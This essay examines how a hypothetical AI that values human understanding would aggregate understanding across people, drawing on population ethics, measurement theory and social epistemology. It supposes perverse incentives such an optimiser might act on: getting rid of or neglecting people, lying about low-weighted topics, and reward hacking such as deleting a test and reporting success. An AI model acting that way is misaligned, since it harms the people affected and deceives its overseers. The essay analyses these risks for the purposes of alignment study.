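# How an AI that values human understanding should add it up across people

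## An AI that values what people understand

An artificial intelligence (AI) whose goal concerns people has to compare outcomes in which different people do well. Suppose its goal is for people to understand the world. One plan gives a few hundred people a deep understanding of physics and medicine and leaves everybody else where they started. Another gives a whole country a modest understanding of both. To rank the plans, the AI needs an aggregation rule, a function that combines individuals' scores into one score for the population, such as their sum or average. Two AIs that differ only in this rule may teach different people, and in some circumstances one of them will have a reason to neglect people, bring new people into existence or get rid of some. The problem belongs partly to social epistemology, which studies knowledge as it passes between people and through institutions, and partly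 to population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of them.

A terminal goal is something an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to another goal. A tutoring system whose only terminal goal is to keep subscribers paying will teach well as long as good teaching keeps them paying. If flattery works better, the system no longer has a reason to teach. An AI whose terminal goal is human understanding would keep teaching even if nobody paid. It would value money, computing power and its own continued operation only as means to that goal.

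To optimise an objective is to search the available courses of action for the one whose predicted result scores highest. Write u₁, …, uₙ for the individual scores, the numbers assigned to each person's understanding before any aggregation, and F for the aggregation rule. The AI then picks the action *a* that maximises

E[ F(u₁, …, uₙ) | *a* ],

the expected value of F if it does *a*. The action can affect everything inside the brackets, including n, the number of people. And nothing in the formula separates the ways of raising F that the designers had in mind, such as teaching, from ways that never occurred to them. A perverse incentive is a reason the objective gives the AI to do something its designers would reject. How much harm a perverse incentive does depends on what the AI is able to do: a program that can only choose the next exercise in an algebra course will do little damage with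 a badly chosen F, while one that can shift school budgets or birth rates could do a great deal.

### From a truth-seeking AI to one that values human understanding

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, is a prominent advocate of the idea that an intellectual goal would make an AI safe for people. Fortune (2023) quoted an early version, in which he said the safest superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would probably be as curious and truthful as possible, because it would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He thought that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system put together are probably less interesting than we are.

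Musk has kept to the idea since. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that xAI's mission is "to understand the universe" and tried to derive human survival from it. He argued that anyone who wants to understand the universe has to exist and be curious, and that a curious AI would want to see where humanity goes. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI that month, and Lichtenberg's *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (2026) listed understanding the "true nature of the universe" as part of the merged company's mission. In October Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that the main principle of alignment, the work of giving an AI acceptable goals, should be truth-seeking and curiosity about the universe. According to an edited Chinese translation of that interview, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), the expected benefit is that the AI would regard human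 civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution.

By December, Musk had also argued that humans could be useful. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most*, he doubted that digital intelligence would be resilient enough to stay reliable, and suggested that humans, who cope well with conditions on Earth, could be a safeguard if it failed.

Patel challenged the first argument by asking whether people, who may be more interesting than rocks, are also more interesting than whatever a superintelligence could make from the same atoms. Musk answered that variety matters as well as quantity. By eliminating humanity, he said, the AI would gain a minuscule increase in the number of near-identical robots and lose everything it could have learned from watching humanity develop. This argument against extermination has some force, as long as people take few resources to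 keep and remain worth studying. It is much less help in settling how many people the AI would keep, or in what condition. A zoologist who wants to know how chimpanzees behave needs some chimpanzees, but can do without most of them. Patel also brought up chimpanzees, pointing out that humans are trying to understand the universe but are not helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones instead. When Patel asked whether a protected zone was the best humans could expect, Musk said he thought that Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would make sure to tell it to. He also conceded that the AI might not adhere to its mission at all.

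Patel also objected that Soviet and Nazi physicists discovered real physics. A mind can be scrupulous about the truth in its own field and still serve terrible ends. Musk replied that scientists trapped in such a system don't necessarily believe in it. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a mind that seeks truth will also care about people.

The deeper weakness is that interest and usefulness are both instrumental reasons, so they protect people only while people serve the AI's terminal goal. An AI that had learned what it wanted to know about us, or had built sturdier backups, would no longer need us for that goal.

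A variant avoids this by aiming for human understanding instead of the AI's own knowledge. SpaceX's description of Grok already leans that way, since it presents the model as part of Musk's mission to enable humanity to understand the universe. An optimiser would treat the two goals very differently. A cosmos that machines understood completely, with no people in it, would be a complete success if the goal is that the AI understands, but under the variant it would contain nobody whose understanding counts. The variant also gives the AI no reason to replace people with robots, however interesting the robots are, and deceiving people usually works against its goal, because false beliefs tend to get in the way of understanding.

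Musk has also spoken well of another goal of this form. In the December interview, which appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he recalled someone at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico proposing that an AI should maximise humanity's overall freedom of action, with people free to do as they like so long as they do not harm others. Freedom, like understanding, belongs to individuals, and the proposal as Musk recounts it has no rule for combining each person's freedom into an overall amount.

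A mission statement is quite different from a training objective. Patel described reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) in which a verifier checks whether the model has solved a puzzle. Musk expected future training to rely on whether a design works when tested against the laws of physics. Neither signal measures what people have come to understand. The AI that values human understanding is best treated as a hypothetical system with a goal simple enough to work through in detail.

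### What understanding adds to knowledge

Suppose I toss a coin to decide whether it is raining, and the coin happens to be right. I have a true belief, but almost no philosopher would say that I know it is raining. Astola and Alfano (2024), in *Social Epistemology*, use this case to distinguish true belief from knowledge. They list what might be missing: a reason I could give, reliable training or perception, or accuracy that comes from an intellectual skill such as a good memory. Philosophers often treat understanding as knowledge plus something further, but they disagree about what must be added. In Astola and Alfano's example, somebody knows that the dishwasher has stopped working but has too poor a grasp of the machine to repair it. Similarly, I can know that a friend has broken off contact without knowing why. Astola and Alfano report two related accounts of what must be added, knowledge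 of causes and knowledge of what makes the difference. On these accounts, a person who understands a thing can say what would have to change for it to turn out otherwise.

How easily an AI can raise its score depends on whether the score counts true beliefs, knowledge or understanding. If it counted true beliefs, the AI could raise it quickly by telling facts to people who trust it. Counting knowledge might allow nearly the same shortcut, since people gain much of their knowledge by taking a reliable source's word. To raise a score for understanding, the AI has to bring people to the point where they can explain a thing themselves, which takes longer and happens at different speeds for different people. An added benefit is that people who looked up every answer from the AI but could explain none of them would score badly.

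### Three choices the goal leaves open

To optimise for people understanding the world, an AI needs that goal expressed as a function. Defining the function requires deciding how to score each person's understanding, whom to count and how to combine the scores.

A nurse understands infection and knows nothing about astronomy, while the reverse is true of an astronomer. To score each person's understanding, somebody has to decide how much each subject matters and whether going from 10 to 20 is as large a gain in understanding as going from 80 to 90.

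The counted population, the people whose scores enter the rule, might be everyone alive when the AI starts, everyone alive at some later date, or everyone who will ever live. It may or may not include newborns, who understand almost nothing yet, and people with advanced dementia, who may never understand more than they do now. Under some of these definitions, but not all, the AI can change who is counted.

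The AI must then combine the individual scores. The total rule adds them up, the average rule divides that sum by the number of people counted, and the minimum rule gives the population the score of its least-informed member. The three decisions interact. The minimum rule depends only on who scores lowest and how low, so it requires little of the scale, whereas the total rule has to treat a point gained by the nurse as equal to a point gained by the astronomer. The total rule also needs a zero level, the score at which adding a person leaves the total unchanged. The position of that zero affects how the rule ranks outcomes only when the number of people can change.

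Instead of adding up individual scores, one could score the group as a unit. Astola and Alfano mention a company that knows how to build a machine too complicated for any one employee to fully understand. The designers would also have to decide whether the AI's goal includes that kind of collective understanding.

### A measure and a target

Most of these rules look harmless because most people know them as measures. For example, a school authority might change its science curriculum and compare the average score before and after. The average works well enough here because roughly the same pupils are tested both times, nobody chose them to change the average, and officials can ignore an odd result or look at something else.

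If a head teacher's salary depends on the average test score, the head teacher has a reason to drill pupils on likely questions and to keep the weakest at home on the day of the test. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart: a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

Drilling pupils for a test makes their scores a worse guide to what they understand. A similar problem in software is reward hacking, in which a system collects the reward without doing the task. Patel's example was a model that deletes the test its code should pass and reports success. Musk answered that physics cannot be fooled, but Patel seems right that people can still be fooled about what the AI did. Even if these problems were solved and the AI could measure each person's understanding exactly, keeping the weakest pupils away would still raise the average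 of those present. The average would be accurate, but the objective would reward something no sane designer wanted. Better tests can't remove that incentive, because it comes from the rule for combining scores and the choice of whom to count.

Philosophers who evaluate institutions by their effect on knowledge have usually not claimed that anyone should maximise that effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2001) describes the approach of Alvin Goldman, who assessed practices such as testimony, science and legal procedure by how well they lead people to true beliefs. It cautions that an institution's epistemic properties, those that concern knowledge and truth, may not be the most important ones and are certainly not the only ones of interest. One can rank two trial systems by how often their verdicts are true without recommending every step that would make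 verdicts truer. Similarly, one can defend a measure of how well a group is doing epistemically and leave open whether anybody ought to promote it. Giving the measure to an optimiser settles that question, because the optimiser will raise the score by every means it has and give up health, privacy or freedom wherever they would lower it.

More knowledge is also sometimes worse. Astola and Alfano cite the case of a person whose curiosity leads them to sit outside an ex-partner's window all night. Some epistemologists conclude from such cases that epistemic goods have value only so far as they contribute to moral goodness. On that view, making understanding a terminal goal is a mistake.

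A sensible designer would presumably not give an AI this goal alone. Giving it other values and forbidding the worst actions would help a good deal, and might keep it from ever acting on the perverse incentives. But those incentives would still conflict with its other values, and even an AI that could only teach would need a rule for choosing whom to teach next.

### Ana, Ben and Chi

The rules are easy to compare in a small example where three people have scores from 0 to 100, and each gains a fixed number of points for every hour the AI spends teaching them.

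| Person | Starting score | Points gained per hour of teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 4 |
| Ben | 40 | 2 |
| Chi | 10 | 1 |

The AI has 10 hours. It can split them in any way, including into fractions of an hour, but it teaches one person at a time and nobody learns from anybody else's lesson. The rates stay constant. Even if Ana received all 10 hours, she would finish at exactly 100, so no split wastes time on someone who has already reached the top of the scale.

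The numbers are simplified, and real pupils do not learn at a constant rate. The example deliberately includes one conflict, which is that the person who already understands most also learns fastest, while the person who understands least gains the least from an hour. For now, the group stays the same three people, and a point represents the same amount of understanding for each of them. These assumptions fix the individual scores and who is counted, so only the aggregation rule is left to choose.

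## Giving one person's understanding a number

In the example of Ana, Ben and Chi, a point stood for the same amount of understanding no matter who gained it or where on the scale they started. The total and average rules both depend on this assumption, which is much harder to satisfy than it looks.

### What a sum assumes

A scale is ordinal if only the order of its numbers means anything. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the runner who came second may have been a tenth of a second or ten minutes behind the winner. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 is the same rise as going from 80 to 90.

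Suppose one teaching plan would leave two people with scores of 90 and 10, and another would leave them with 50 and 45. The total rule ranks the first plan higher, by 100 to 95. Replacing every score with its square root keeps the scores in the same order, but the first plan now totals 12.6 and the second 13.8. An AI following the total rule should therefore switch plans, although what each plan would teach hasn't changed. The average rule reverses its ranking too. The minimum rule ranks the second plan higher on both scales, because that plan's lowest score is higher on both.

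Fixing the ends of the scale, say at 0 for no understanding and 100 for complete understanding, doesn't settle the scores in between. Taking the square root of every score and multiplying it by 10 leaves the ends where they were, but turns 10 into 32 and 50 into 71. Other rescalings would change whom the AI teaches first. An hour of teaching raises Ana from 60 to 64 and Chi from 10 to 11, so Ana gains more points. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal percentage gains, Chi gains more.

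An interval scale for each person is not enough for adding scores across people if the units differ. Suppose an hour's teaching would raise either a nurse's score by 6 or an astronomer's by 4, so the AI would teach the nurse. If the designers had marked the astronomer out of 200 instead of 100, the same lesson would raise the astronomer's score by 8, and the AI would teach the astronomer.

If the number of people, n, is fixed, the designers can replace every score u with a + bu, where b is positive, without changing how the total rule ranks plans, because the new total is na plus b times the old one. Using a different b for different people, or taking the square root of every score, can change the ranking. If n varies between plans, so does na, and the position of zero then matters. A designer might also take square roots on purpose, out of moral concern for people who understand little,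 but that would presuppose a scale that already measures understanding.

### What the AI would count

Philosophers who write about understanding mostly agree that it comes in degrees, but they disagree about what increases when someone understands something better.

In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp (2015) says that how well a person understands a phenomenon depends on how close they come to an ideal. In the ideal case, they know everything there is to know about it and their knowledge is fully connected, meaning that they hold each belief on the basis of the facts that support or explain it. Kelp's example is someone who knows four things about a strip of litmus paper: a drop of some substance turned it from blue to red, acids and only acids do this, the substance was an acid, and that is why the strip turned red. Ordinarily we would say this person understands what happened fairly well.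 But if they heard each fact from a different informant in a different language and have never put the four together, Kelp thinks they understand little or nothing of it, and learning more facts in the same disconnected way would hardly help.

An AI that followed Kelp would count the facts a person knows about a subject and the connections the person has made among them. Reading an encyclopaedia aloud to someone would add very little to the total. Kelp declines to work out a precise measure, so it remains open how much a connection is worth compared with another fact. Kelp does mention the tempting idea that comprehensiveness measures the breadth of someone's understanding and connectedness measures its depth.

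Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, doubts that a single ideal of understanding suits every context, and instead describes degrees of understanding directly. On this account, a person understands a subject, such as the tides, through a theory, such as Newton's theory of gravitation. If they are sufficiently committed to the theory, their understanding is better the better they grasp it (that is, can use it), the better it answers to the facts, and the better justified their commitment is. An AI using this account would have three numbers per person for each subject. A sailor might reliably predict high water from a mistaken theory of the tides, while a student has good reason to accept Newton's theory but can't work out anything with it. The sailor has the better grasp, but the student's theory answers better to the facts and the student's commitment is better justified.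 The AI can't determine which of them understands the tides better until somebody decides how to weigh the three numbers against each other.

Other philosophers, among whom Baumberger lists Alison Hills, hold that a person who understands something can apply it to actual and hypothetical cases by drawing conclusions and giving explanations. On this view, the AI would count the tasks a person can do, such as explaining why the strip turned red or saying what would have happened with vinegar or plain water. Kelp argues that such abilities aren't essential, because a being that knew everything but could not draw a single inference would still understand everything. He may be right about omniscient beings, but his objection matters little to an AI that teaches humans, who need to draw inferences because they don't know everything.

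Any of these accounts would help an AI notice that a pupil understands the tides better this month than last. In all of them, whether someone simply "understands" a subject also depends on the context. Kelp repeats the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's example of a person who may count as understanding the geography of Scotland among primary-school teachers discussing an exam, but not among professors hiring for a chair in geography. So an AI that counted the people who understand geography would also need a fixed standard. None of the accounts provides a unit that would make one person's step from poor to fair understanding equal to another's step from good to excellent.

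### What rescaling does to real tests

Counting tasks is roughly what a school test does, and Bond and Lang (2012) argue in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* that test designers have not solved the problem of giving understanding a number. They imagine a perfect test of three skills that pupils always acquire in the same order. If the skills are reading and writing English, reading and writing Latin, and conversing fluently in Latin, few people would say that each adds as much as the one before. Yet the scores that seem natural, 0, 1, 2 and 3, rise by the same amount with each skill.

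More sophisticated scoring has the same problem. Item response theory, a standard statistical method, gives each pupil an ability number and each question a difficulty number, chosen to fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. Stretching the ability scale by any increasing function, and adjusting the formula to match, leaves the fit unchanged. Some researchers make an exception for the simplest version, the Rasch scale, on which one extra point of ability always raises the logarithm of the odds of a right answer by one. This gives a point a constant meaning in terms of the odds of answering correctly, but somebody would still have to argue that equal steps in the log-odds are equal steps in understanding.

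Bond and Lang tested how much this matters in practice. Earlier research had found a modest gap in reading scores between Black and white American children at the start of kindergarten and a much wider one by the end of third grade. They used two large surveys, one that followed children who started kindergarten in 1998 and one of children whose mothers were already in a long-running national study. In each grade, they measured the gap as the difference between the two groups' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are). Then they searched for rescalings that kept the scores in the same order but made the gap grow as little or as much as possible. They also looked for scales on which children's early scores best predicted their later ones.

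| Scale | Growth of the gap, kindergarten survey | Growth of the gap, mothers' survey |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Chosen to minimise growth | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| Chosen to maximise growth | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Chosen to predict later scores | 0.26 | −0.05 |

In the mothers' survey, the published scores show the gap widening from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade. For the same children and answers, the scale that minimises growth shows the gap nearly closing, from 0.24 to 0.06.

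It is fair to complain that Bond and Lang looked for extremes. In the mothers' survey, the two extreme scales consist mostly of groups of almost equal scores separated by large jumps, and Bond and Lang admit that this may not be intuitively appealing. The last row of the table is harder to dismiss, because they chose those scales for a sensible purpose, and in the mothers' survey that choice alone turned a widening gap into a slightly narrowing one. This result still calls for some caution, because they fitted the scale to kindergarten scores, and about 18 percent of the third-graders scored higher than any kindergartner had.

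Some comparisons between groups hold under every order-preserving rescaling. Bond and Lang credit a 1983 observation by Spencer, which for two groups of equal size means we can rank each group's scores from lowest to highest and compare them place by place. If one group is at least as high at every place and higher at some, no such rescaling can give the other a higher total. If each group is ahead somewhere, one rescaling gives the first group the higher total and another gives it to the second. This is true of the pairs (90, 10) and (50, 45), and of most choices an AI would find difficult, since one plan usually does more for those at the top and another for those at the bottom.

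Designers could choose a scale by assuming that ability follows a bell curve and rescaling the scores to fit, but there is no consensus on how children's ability is distributed. Percentile ranks are not neutral either, because they also rescale the scores, with equal steps between neighbouring ranks. They would also be useless as a target if the AI ranked people against one another, because moving one person up moves someone else down, so the average rank never changes.

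The most promising method, as Bond and Lang explain, ties scores to an outcome that matters. If people care about test scores because they affect earnings, a point can be worth whatever it adds to earnings. An AI that values understanding for its own sake can't use this method, because it would be adding up expected earnings rather than understanding. Its designers would have to judge directly which gains are equally large, for instance whether learning to read is as big a step as learning calculus. They can make these judgements carefully and consult other people, but more test data won't remove the need for them.

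### Phoebe and Daphne

A single score for each person has to combine everything that person understands, so aggregation is already a problem for one person, before any scores are added across people.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks which of two imaginary people has the better state of mind. Phoebe has very accurate credences, or degrees of confidence, in a million propositions. Daphne has credences in the same million propositions and in 999 million others, but each of hers is only slightly more accurate than inaccurate.

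Adding up accuracy favours Daphne over Phoebe. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, gives a credence c in a true proposition a penalty of (1 − c)², which is 0 for complete confidence and 0.25 for a credence of one half. Subtracting the penalty from 0.25 gives a score that rewards accuracy instead of only punishing error. If Phoebe is 99 percent confident of each of her million truths, she scores 0.2499 for each and about 250,000 in total. If Daphne is 50.1 percent confident of each of her billion, she scores only 0.000999 for each but 999,000 in total. Her total is about four times Phoebe's, even though she barely leans towards believing any of her truths.

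Talbot reports in *Repugnant Accuracy* that Pettigrew accepts this kind of result because he thinks every way of avoiding it has equally implausible consequences. Talbot finds the result incredible. He compares certainty about all the wisdom humanity will ever acquire with a vast number of faint inklings about whether there are particles at arbitrary points in space and time. If faint inklings add up, enough of them must be better than all human wisdom. Talbot concludes that whatever we are adding up isn't of real value.

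He agrees with Pettigrew that the familiar repairs fail, and his reasons are easier to appreciate if one imagines an AI acting on each repair:

- **Averaging a person's accuracy over the propositions they have a view on.** A mind with one perfectly certain true belief then ties with an omniscient mind. The AI would have reason to make people forget whatever they were unsure of.
- **Counting only penalties.** The raw Brier score does this. Learning about a new subject could never improve a person's score, and any remaining doubt about it would lower the score, so the AI would do best to leave new subjects alone.
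- **Setting a high bar, so that any credence in a truth below, say, 0.9 counts against a person.** Enough credences of 0.89 in true propositions would then be worse than complete confidence in one falsehood, and the AI might choose to teach the falsehood.
- **Letting each credence count for less the more of them a person has.** Then adding a modestly accurate belief can do more harm, by shrinking the value of the excellent ones, than it does good. In some cases adding a few inaccurate beliefs would be better than adding many accurate ones.

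Pettigrew and Talbot write about accuracy, which is less demanding than understanding. On Kelp's account, Daphne would score close to zero, because being 50.1 percent confident of something is not knowing it. This removes the crudest version of the problem, but the problem returns for a mind that has a slight but real understanding of each of a billion phenomena. Trivia also remains a problem, because Kelp's ideal of knowing everything about a phenomenon includes the dull facts.

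### Trivia and weighting by importance

Talbot's own solution starts from the common-sense idea that some things are hardly worth knowing, such as the number of dust motes on a desk or the phone number of a stranger's grandparents in 1972. He divides topics into interesting and boring ones. For the solution to work, he argues, accuracy about boring topics must be worth either nothing or an infinitesimal amount, so little that no quantity of it could equal the value of one accurate credence about something interesting. If it had any ordinary positive value, however small, knowing the locations of enough particles would be worth more than human wisdom.

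People's limited time and memory make the repair easier. Suppose a person can memorise a phone number in 10 seconds, and that 50 hours of lessons would give them a decent grasp of how infections spread, worth 1,000 points. If each phone number earns one point, and we ignore forgetting, 50 hours of phone numbers earn 18,000 points, so the AI will teach phone numbers. If each earns a hundredth of a point, they earn only 180, so the AI will teach about infection. A low weight can therefore be enough, but only while trivia stays slow to learn. If the AI found a way to get phone numbers into memory a hundred times faster, they would earn 18,000 points again. A capable optimiser would look for such a shortcut, which is a reason to prefer Talbot's weight of zero.

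Giving boring topics zero weight has drawbacks too, and the worst is that the AI loses any reason within its goal to be honest about them. False beliefs about these topics wouldn't lower a person's score, so the AI could lie to somebody about the bus timetable to keep them in a lesson for another hour. It would need a separate commitment to honesty.

Talbot is most concerned about a subtler problem. Suppose somebody is 70 percent confident of a claim A but only 40 percent confident of the weaker claim "A or C". This is incoherent, since "A or C" can't be less likely than A. If both claims count, 55 percent confidence in each gets a smaller Brier penalty whatever turns out to be true. But if "A or C" is left out of the score because it is boring, and A is true, the incoherent person gets the smaller penalty, 0.09 against 0.20. The AI would then have no reason to correct the incoherence, and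 would lose points by moving the person to the coherent pair. A score that also counted connections between beliefs, as Kelp's account suggests, would restore some of the incentive to make the person's beliefs coherent.

Giving trivia no weight would not stop the AI from teaching dull facts that help people understand something else. For example, it could still have reason to teach a pupil the boiling point of ethanol if knowing it helps the pupil understand distillation.

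It is much harder to say what makes a topic important. Talbot leaves open whether interest depends partly on practical concerns, and whether the same topic can be interesting in some circumstances and boring in others. The second question is urgent for an AI. If a topic counts because people care about it, the AI can raise its score by getting them to care about whatever is quickest to teach. Fixing the weights in advance would remove that incentive, but it would also lock in the designers' views about what is worth knowing, including their mistakes.

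Measuring a person's understanding seems to require a judgement about what is important, even if each belief is weighted by how much else it helps the person explain. That weighting gives a phone number almost no value and the germ theory of disease a great deal. But the AI could invent an elaborate game, with hundreds of rules and a long history of matches, and teach people that. Facts about the game would be true and would explain one another very well, yet most of us would say that people who had spent years on it understood very little of the world.

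Weighting by importance also doesn't settle how to compare breadth with depth among the subjects that matter. Talbot concedes that his problem returns when all the faint inklings are about interesting topics. He suggests either that there may be too few interesting propositions for the inklings to outweigh real knowledge, or that we could accept the result in this limited case, where it seems less absurd. An AI that adds up understanding across important subjects might still give everybody a smattering of all of them and nobody a mastery of any. It is debatable whether that would be a bad education, whereas memorising phone numbers clearly would be.

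Talbot's repair also applies only within a single mind. Designers can decide that knowing a phone number counts for nothing without wronging anybody. To do the same with people, they would have to claim that some lives add nothing or almost nothing to the value of the world, however well they go for those living them, and Talbot calls that claim untenable. So even after excluding trivia, designers who add scores across people could not discount a person's slight understanding merely because it is that person's.

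## Scoring what a group understands between its members

So far, each score has measured one person's understanding. Collective understanding might also count, as in the case of the company whose machine is too complicated for any one employee to understand. If it does, an AI could raise its score by improving what a group understands together, even if no single member understands much.

The total, average and minimum rules can't measure what a group understands between its members, because they score each person separately and then combine the scores (score-then-combine). The alternative, combine-then-score, merges the members' beliefs into one state, as though the group were a single person, and then scores that state.

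The two are easy to confuse because they sometimes involve the same arithmetic. Alvin Goldman compared two groups of four people with different degrees of belief in a true claim, P.

| Group | Degrees of belief in P | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Group 2 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.75 |

Goldman took the mean and concluded that Group 2 is doing better. On one reading, the mean of 0.75 is the group's own degree of belief in P, and it scores well because it is fairly close to 1. On another, each person's degree of belief is also their accuracy score, and the mean combines the four scores.

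With a different scoring formula, the methods can disagree. Suppose the score is the Brier penalty, (1 − c)², and Ana and Ben have credences of 1 and 0.2 in P, while two of their neighbours both have 0.55. Combining first lets Ana's confidence make up for Ben's mistake. Their joint credence is 0.6, so their penalty is 0.16, smaller than the neighbours' 0.20. Scoring first gives Ana a penalty of 0 and Ben a penalty of 0.64, which average 0.32, so the neighbours do better.

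### Turning many people's beliefs into one set

The simplest way to construct a group's beliefs is to hold a vote on each claim. Suppose one member believes P, Q and R, another rejects all three, and a third believes P and Q but rejects R. Two of the three accept P, two accept Q and one accepts R, so by majority rule the group believes P and Q and rejects R.

Majority voting can make a group's judgments contradict each other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, three judges must decide whether a defendant had a duty not to do something and whether the defendant did it. The defendant is liable if and only if both are true. One judge accepts both claims, and the other two each accept a different one. Each claim therefore has a majority, but two of the three judges deny liability. The court accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that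 follows from them.

*Group Understanding* (Boyd 2021) describes a similar problem for explanations: asking members about each reason and asking them about the whole explanation can give different results. Suppose a famine had three causes: drought, war and a bad export policy. Ana knows about the drought and the war, Ben about the war and the exports, and Chi about the drought and the exports. Most members know each cause, so the group would count as understanding all three if its members voted on them separately, but it would count as understanding nothing if they voted on the full explanation, because no one knows all three. An AI that scored the group by separate votes would have no reason to tell Ana about the exports.

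Voting also leaves out whatever only a minority knows. If three people all believe A and B, and each also knows one truth that the others don't, the majority believes only A and B. Belief merging avoids this by putting everybody's beliefs into one set and removing as few as possible to make the set consistent. These three people would then have five beliefs between them.

When people disagree, there may be several ways to make their combined beliefs consistent. Suppose one person believes A and "if A then B", while another believes A, C and not-B. Together, A and "if A then B" imply B, which contradicts not-B. Removing any one of these three beliefs resolves the contradiction, and C stays in every case. Merging rules differ in which belief they remove, and if B is true, a rule that keeps not-B leaves the group with a false belief.

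### Two laboratories and a predator

The best argument for merging beliefs is that it can account for a division of labour. Suppose all twenty scientists in two vaccine laboratories, ten in each, know equally much. In one laboratory each scientist specialises in a different area, and in the other they all know exactly the same things. Most people would say the specialists' laboratory knows more about vaccines. Belief merging can give that laboratory a higher score, but any rule that scores the scientists separately must give both laboratories the same score, because the ten individual scores are the same in each.

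The argument against scoring the group's belief starts from ten simple creatures that can believe either that a predator is nearby or that it isn't. A predator is nearby. One system of warning calls would lead nine of them to the truth, and another would lead eight. The first system is better if we care how many creatures get it right. But on a majority vote the group believes the truth in both cases, so the systems tie. Requiring nine votes for a group belief would score nine above eight, but then eight would tie with seven. An AI using the majority vote would stop giving warnings once six creatures believed the truth.

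A group belief that comes in degrees does better. If the group's credence is the average of its members' credences, it is 0.9 under one warning system and 0.8 under the other. Averaging can also give the specialists a higher score. Suppose each of ten areas has one truth to know, and each scientist has a credence of 1 in any truth they know and 0.5 in the rest. The specialists' laboratory then has an average credence of 0.55 in all ten truths, while the duplicates' laboratory has 1 in one truth and 0.5 in the other nine. If the score for each truth is 0.25 minus the Brier penalty, the specialists score 0.475 in total and the duplicates 0.25.

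This is a reasonable compromise, but it oddly counts a laboratory with a leading expert on a question as only 55 percent confident of the answer, even though anyone there could easily ask the expert. The AI would also gain nineteen times as much from teaching a truth to the first scientist as from teaching it to the tenth.

### What an AI would do with a pooled score

Under full pooling, a topic counts as soon as one person understands it, so teaching it to anyone else adds nothing to the score. In a country of a million people, with a syllabus of 1,000 topics that each take 50 hours to learn, the AI could get the full score with 50,000 hours of teaching. It could teach 1,000 people one topic each, or train 25 experts for 2,000 hours each, which is about a year of full-time study. Both plans get the same score, and both leave at least 999,000 people without a single lesson. Teaching every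 topic to everyone would take 50 billion hours and would not raise the score.

An AI that planned ahead would train some substitutes, because experts die and forget. Suppose each expert has an independent 1 percent chance of dying or forgetting their topic before the AI can train a replacement. With one expert per topic, the country should expect to lose 10 of its 1,000 topics. A second expert per topic reduces the expected loss to 0.1 topics and a third to 0.001, so the AI would have very little reason to train a fourth. It would also have little reason to correct anybody else's mistakes, provided the merging rule uses the experts' answers when people disagree.

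Scoring a group by its best-informed member is even cruder. With 10 hours to teach Ana, Ben and Chi, the AI would spend them all on Ana, taking her from 60 to 100. If Ana were ill that week, it would have no reason to teach anybody, because 10 hours would take Ben only to 60, level with Ana, and Chi only to 20. This rule doesn't even reward specialisation, since ten specialists score no higher than one of them would alone. It seems wrong to call this a group score when it depends on only one member.

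Some real groups resemble this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, in many organisations the chief executive's belief effectively settles what the organisation believes. An AI that scored the organisation's official view would tutor the chief executive and could ignore the staff.

### Whether understanding can be pooled at all

Belief merging assumes that a group has whatever its members have, which is more plausible for facts than for understanding. Kelp's observer of the litmus paper knew four relevant facts but understood little or nothing, because the facts were unconnected. A group of four people who each knew one of those facts would hardly understand more.

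Boyd takes this problem seriously but still defends group understanding. On Boyd's account, understanding something requires accurately representing it and the reasons for it, and grasping how those reasons support it. It is hard to see how a group could grasp anything if none of its members does. Boyd compares this to four friends who pull a drowning man out of a river with a rope that none of them could hold alone. Similarly, on this view, a group can grasp an explanation if its members have the pieces between them and rely on one another, each recognising that they are working towards a shared goal they couldn't reach alone.

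Boyd's main example compares two garages. Both employ equally skilled specialists in areas such as brakes and alignment. In one garage the specialists trust each other and talk, while in the other they work separately and keep rechecking each other's work. A car comes in with a strange noise caused by its brakes and alignment together. Either garage could get rid of the noise, but Boyd thinks only the first could explain it to the owner, so only the first understands it. If Boyd is right, belief merging measures the wrong thing, because it could give both garages the same score.

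An AI that valued this kind of group understanding would have good reason to build teams whose members trust each other, but also a perverse incentive to keep those members dependent on each other. Boyd says that when one student does all the work on a group project, the student understands the topic and the group does not, because the reliance isn't mutual. So if a mechanic learned enough to diagnose every fault alone, the garage could lose its group understanding, and an AI that scored only group understanding might refuse to teach her.

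One could object that groups help to produce understanding but never possess it. Boyd replies that somebody or something must understand how to repair a whole car, and no individual mechanic does. But perhaps there is no single understanding to possess, only several people who each understand a part. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, similarly argues that when we say a group solved a problem, we need only mean that several agents brought about the solution. Boyd's example of the noise also seems weaker than he suggests, because if the mechanics talk until one of them can tell the owner exactly what was wrong, that mechanic presumably understands it.

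Khalifa and Goldberg, in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, defend a similar view of whole disciplines, but leave open what to say about smaller groups such as laboratories. They think "the neuroscientific community understands hunger's effects on aggression" is a loose but convenient way to say that at least one neuroscientist understands these effects, partly thanks to the community, and has communicated this in the way the community expects, usually by publishing. In one review article they describe, a single paragraph on hunger and aggression draws on twelve publications by 67 co-authors. Even though dozens of people contributed to the explanation, the one who understands it can still be an individual reader.

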